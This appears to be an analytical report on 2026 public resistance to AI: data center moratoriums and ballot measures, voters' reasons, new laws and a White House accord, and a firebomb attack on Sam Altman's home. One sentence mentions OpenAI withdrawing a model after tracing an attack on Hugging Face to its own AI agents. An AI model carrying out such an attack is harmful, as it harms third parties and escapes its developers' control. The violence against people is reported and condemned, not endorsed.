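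In New Brunswick, New Jersey, more than 300 people came to a council meeting in a room built for 80. The council voted unanimously to remove data centers from its plan for the site and restore a park, less than two weeks after the project became public, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026).

Many places have banned data centers altogether, usually for a limited time. Local governments passed 173 of these moratoriums in June 2026, up from eight in June 2025, according to *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026). Burke counted more than 500 bans in force at the start of August (*Data Center Bans Top 500 as New York, Texas Join Pushback*). The National League of Cities found only 76 local governments that had tried to pass one, but its list was not meant to be complete (*Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds*,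 Route Fifty, 2026).

In the elections of 3 November, voters favored tighter limits on data centers in 46 of the 47 local measures decided, according to a count by Ballotpedia, a reference site on American elections, cited in *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people. The headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) is misleading, because the article identifies only about six places that voted for outright bans. Other measures imposed temporary pauses or limits on size.

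The moratoriums have delayed little construction so far. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared them with the records of thousands of planned projects and found three they were likely to delay, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts. That is about 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts of new capacity it expects in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) explains that a moratorium usually blocks new applications but does not affect existing permits. Michigan's 45 moratoriums affect almost none of the capacity planned there.

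The 6 percent is probably too low as a measure of all opposition. It leaves out Texas, where the governor told regulators to stop issuing permits for data centers, and it covers only moratoriums, so a single refusal like New Brunswick's doesn't count. Data Center Watch's totals may be too high. According to Goldman Sachs, developers often apply in several regions at once and then build on the best site, so a refusal may move a data center to another town instead of preventing it.

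### Why people object to them

Most of the reasons people give for opposing AI data centers have little to do with AI itself. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65 percent of respondents opposed one in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. Deseret News (2026) lists noise, light and land use among the top complaints near proposed sites. A factory that used as much power and water would provoke most of the same objections, so a community's refusal of a data center is weak evidence that fear of AI is slowing its development.

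Dislike of AI may still play a part, because people put up with noise more readily for something they want. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) includes the economic impact of AI among voters' concerns. *Midterm rout for data centers* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports another poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote, but that result combines the two subjects. A pollster could separate them by describing the same building to two random groups, as an AI data center to one and as a data center for streaming television to the other.

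Some of the complaints are well founded. Tom's Hardware describes an AI data center project that used 29 million gallons of water over 15 months before neighbors noticed low water pressure. Altman says 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as growing one almond. Both figures could be right, because a small amount per query can add up to more than one town's pipes can supply.

Resistance has also produced some protection for residents. In July a committee of the House of Representatives voted 52 to 0 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would require large data centers to pay for their own upgrades to the electricity grid. But resistance can replace one harm with another, as happened when Germany closed nuclear reactors and burned more coal. Partly in response to complaints about electricity, companies have begun to build their own power plants, many of which burn gas, so people who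 were worried about their bills may get dirtier air.

### Laws and the White House accord

Large majorities tell pollsters they want AI companies to meet safety standards. These polls don't show that public opinion caused any particular law, since politicians also listen to experts, companies and one another. Direct evidence would be a legislator changing her vote after hearing from constituents, or a public vote on the law itself.

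| Decision | What it does | Evidence that public opinion drove it |
|---|---|---|
| Local ballot measures, November 2026 | Ban, pause or limit data centers | Direct, because voters made the decision |
| New York executive order, July 2026 | Pauses state permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more | Circumstantial: it followed a wave of local bans |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Makes the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | No direct evidence |
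| Illinois's HB 3773, in force since January 2026 | Forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate | No direct evidence |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Commits six companies to internal controls and outside auditors, with no legal force | No direct evidence |
| President Trump's refusal to slow AI | Leaves the pace to the companies | None: most people tell pollsters they want a slower pace |

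The two state laws took effect in 2026, but legislators passed Illinois's in 2024 and California's in 2025, so this year's incidents can't have caused them. California's governor vetoed a stricter safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, after OpenAI lobbied against it. He then appointed a panel of experts, and the 2025 law, SB 53, drew on their report. Public worry may have made the governor more willing to sign it, but that is a guess.

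Legislators can also move against public opinion. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* reported in April that OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill that would limit its liability for serious harm caused by its models. The protection would apply if the company had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Huang complains about this kind of proposal when he says that companies want relief from existing law.

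Trump and the six companies, including Nvidia, signed the White House accord on 29 September, five weeks before the elections. The accord may have been a response to worried voters, but it also followed the summer's incidents. The idea of outside checks could have come from the industry, since Amodei had asked for independent evaluators inside the companies 17 days before the signing. The Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI* (2026) that Trump ruled out holding the technology back.

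He conceded more on electricity. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that he got technology companies, governors and utilities to pledge that data centers would pay their own way. But he also said that communities that reject data centers will end up "backwards and poor", according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

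Maine's governor, Janet Mills, similarly distinguished local effects from AI itself when her state came close to imposing the first statewide ban on data centers. She wrote that a moratorium was appropriate because of what large data centers had done to the environment and electricity rates in other states, but she objected that the bill made no exception for a project that the town of Jay wanted. Her reasons didn't include any danger from AI. Politicians seem to respond more readily to electricity bills than to a possible catastrophe, perhaps because voters can see whether their bills go down.

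The evidence that fear makes companies more careful is also thin. OpenAI stopped using the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack within a week of tracing the attack to its own agents. The attack is enough to explain that decision, although the prospect of public anger may have made it easier.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors say that at about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to an outer gate. Less than an hour later, they say, he struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt.

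*Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) quotes court documents about a text that police found on the suspect. The text discussed "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman. In it, the suspect allegedly wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to lead by example. According to Newsmax's *Altman Suspect Urged 'Luigi-ing' Tech CEOs* (2026), he had told a podcast's producers months earlier that he had considered attacking technology executives, though in a recorded interview he called such violence "not practical".

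If the documents are accurate, fear of extinction was part of his motive. His lawyer attributes the attack to a mental health crisis involving acute psychosis. Both accounts could be true, because a psychotic person can act on a belief that many healthy people share.

In May he pleaded not guilty to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). He also faces federal charges. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that on 8 July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. When the judge set that date, no court had ruled on the charges or tested either account of his motive.

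Groups that campaign against dangerous AI condemned the attack. The head of the Future of Life Institute said violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful systems, said the suspect had no role in the group but had posted 34 messages on its online forum. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators had flagged one as ambiguous.

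Hours after the attack, Altman wrote on his blog that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, found the request unconvincing from someone who had spent a decade warning that AI might end humanity. The two statements are consistent, since a person can think a danger is real and still want people to discuss it calmly. But Altman didn't say which rhetoric he meant, or whether it included his own.

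Other violence that spring had different or disputed causes. Someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data center project, and left a note reading "no data centers". Calmer talk about extinction would probably not have prevented that shooting. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* counts a shooting near Altman's home a few days later as a second attack on him, but Platformer reports that OpenAI called it unrelated. Axios found no clear trend of violence over AI.

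The April attack is weak evidence against voicing fear. Going by The Argument's poll, tens of millions of voters think AI is likely to make humanity extinct, and hardly any of them have attacked anyone. That belief also doesn't justify the attack, because killing one chief executive would leave his company and its competitors free to continue developing AI.

The attack counts somewhat more against exaggeration. A speaker who presents a 10 percent guess as a certainty misinforms every listener and may convince a desperate listener that he has nothing to lose. Even this evidence is weak, because nobody has shown that the suspect was responding to an exaggerated warning or that more careful wording would have stopped him.
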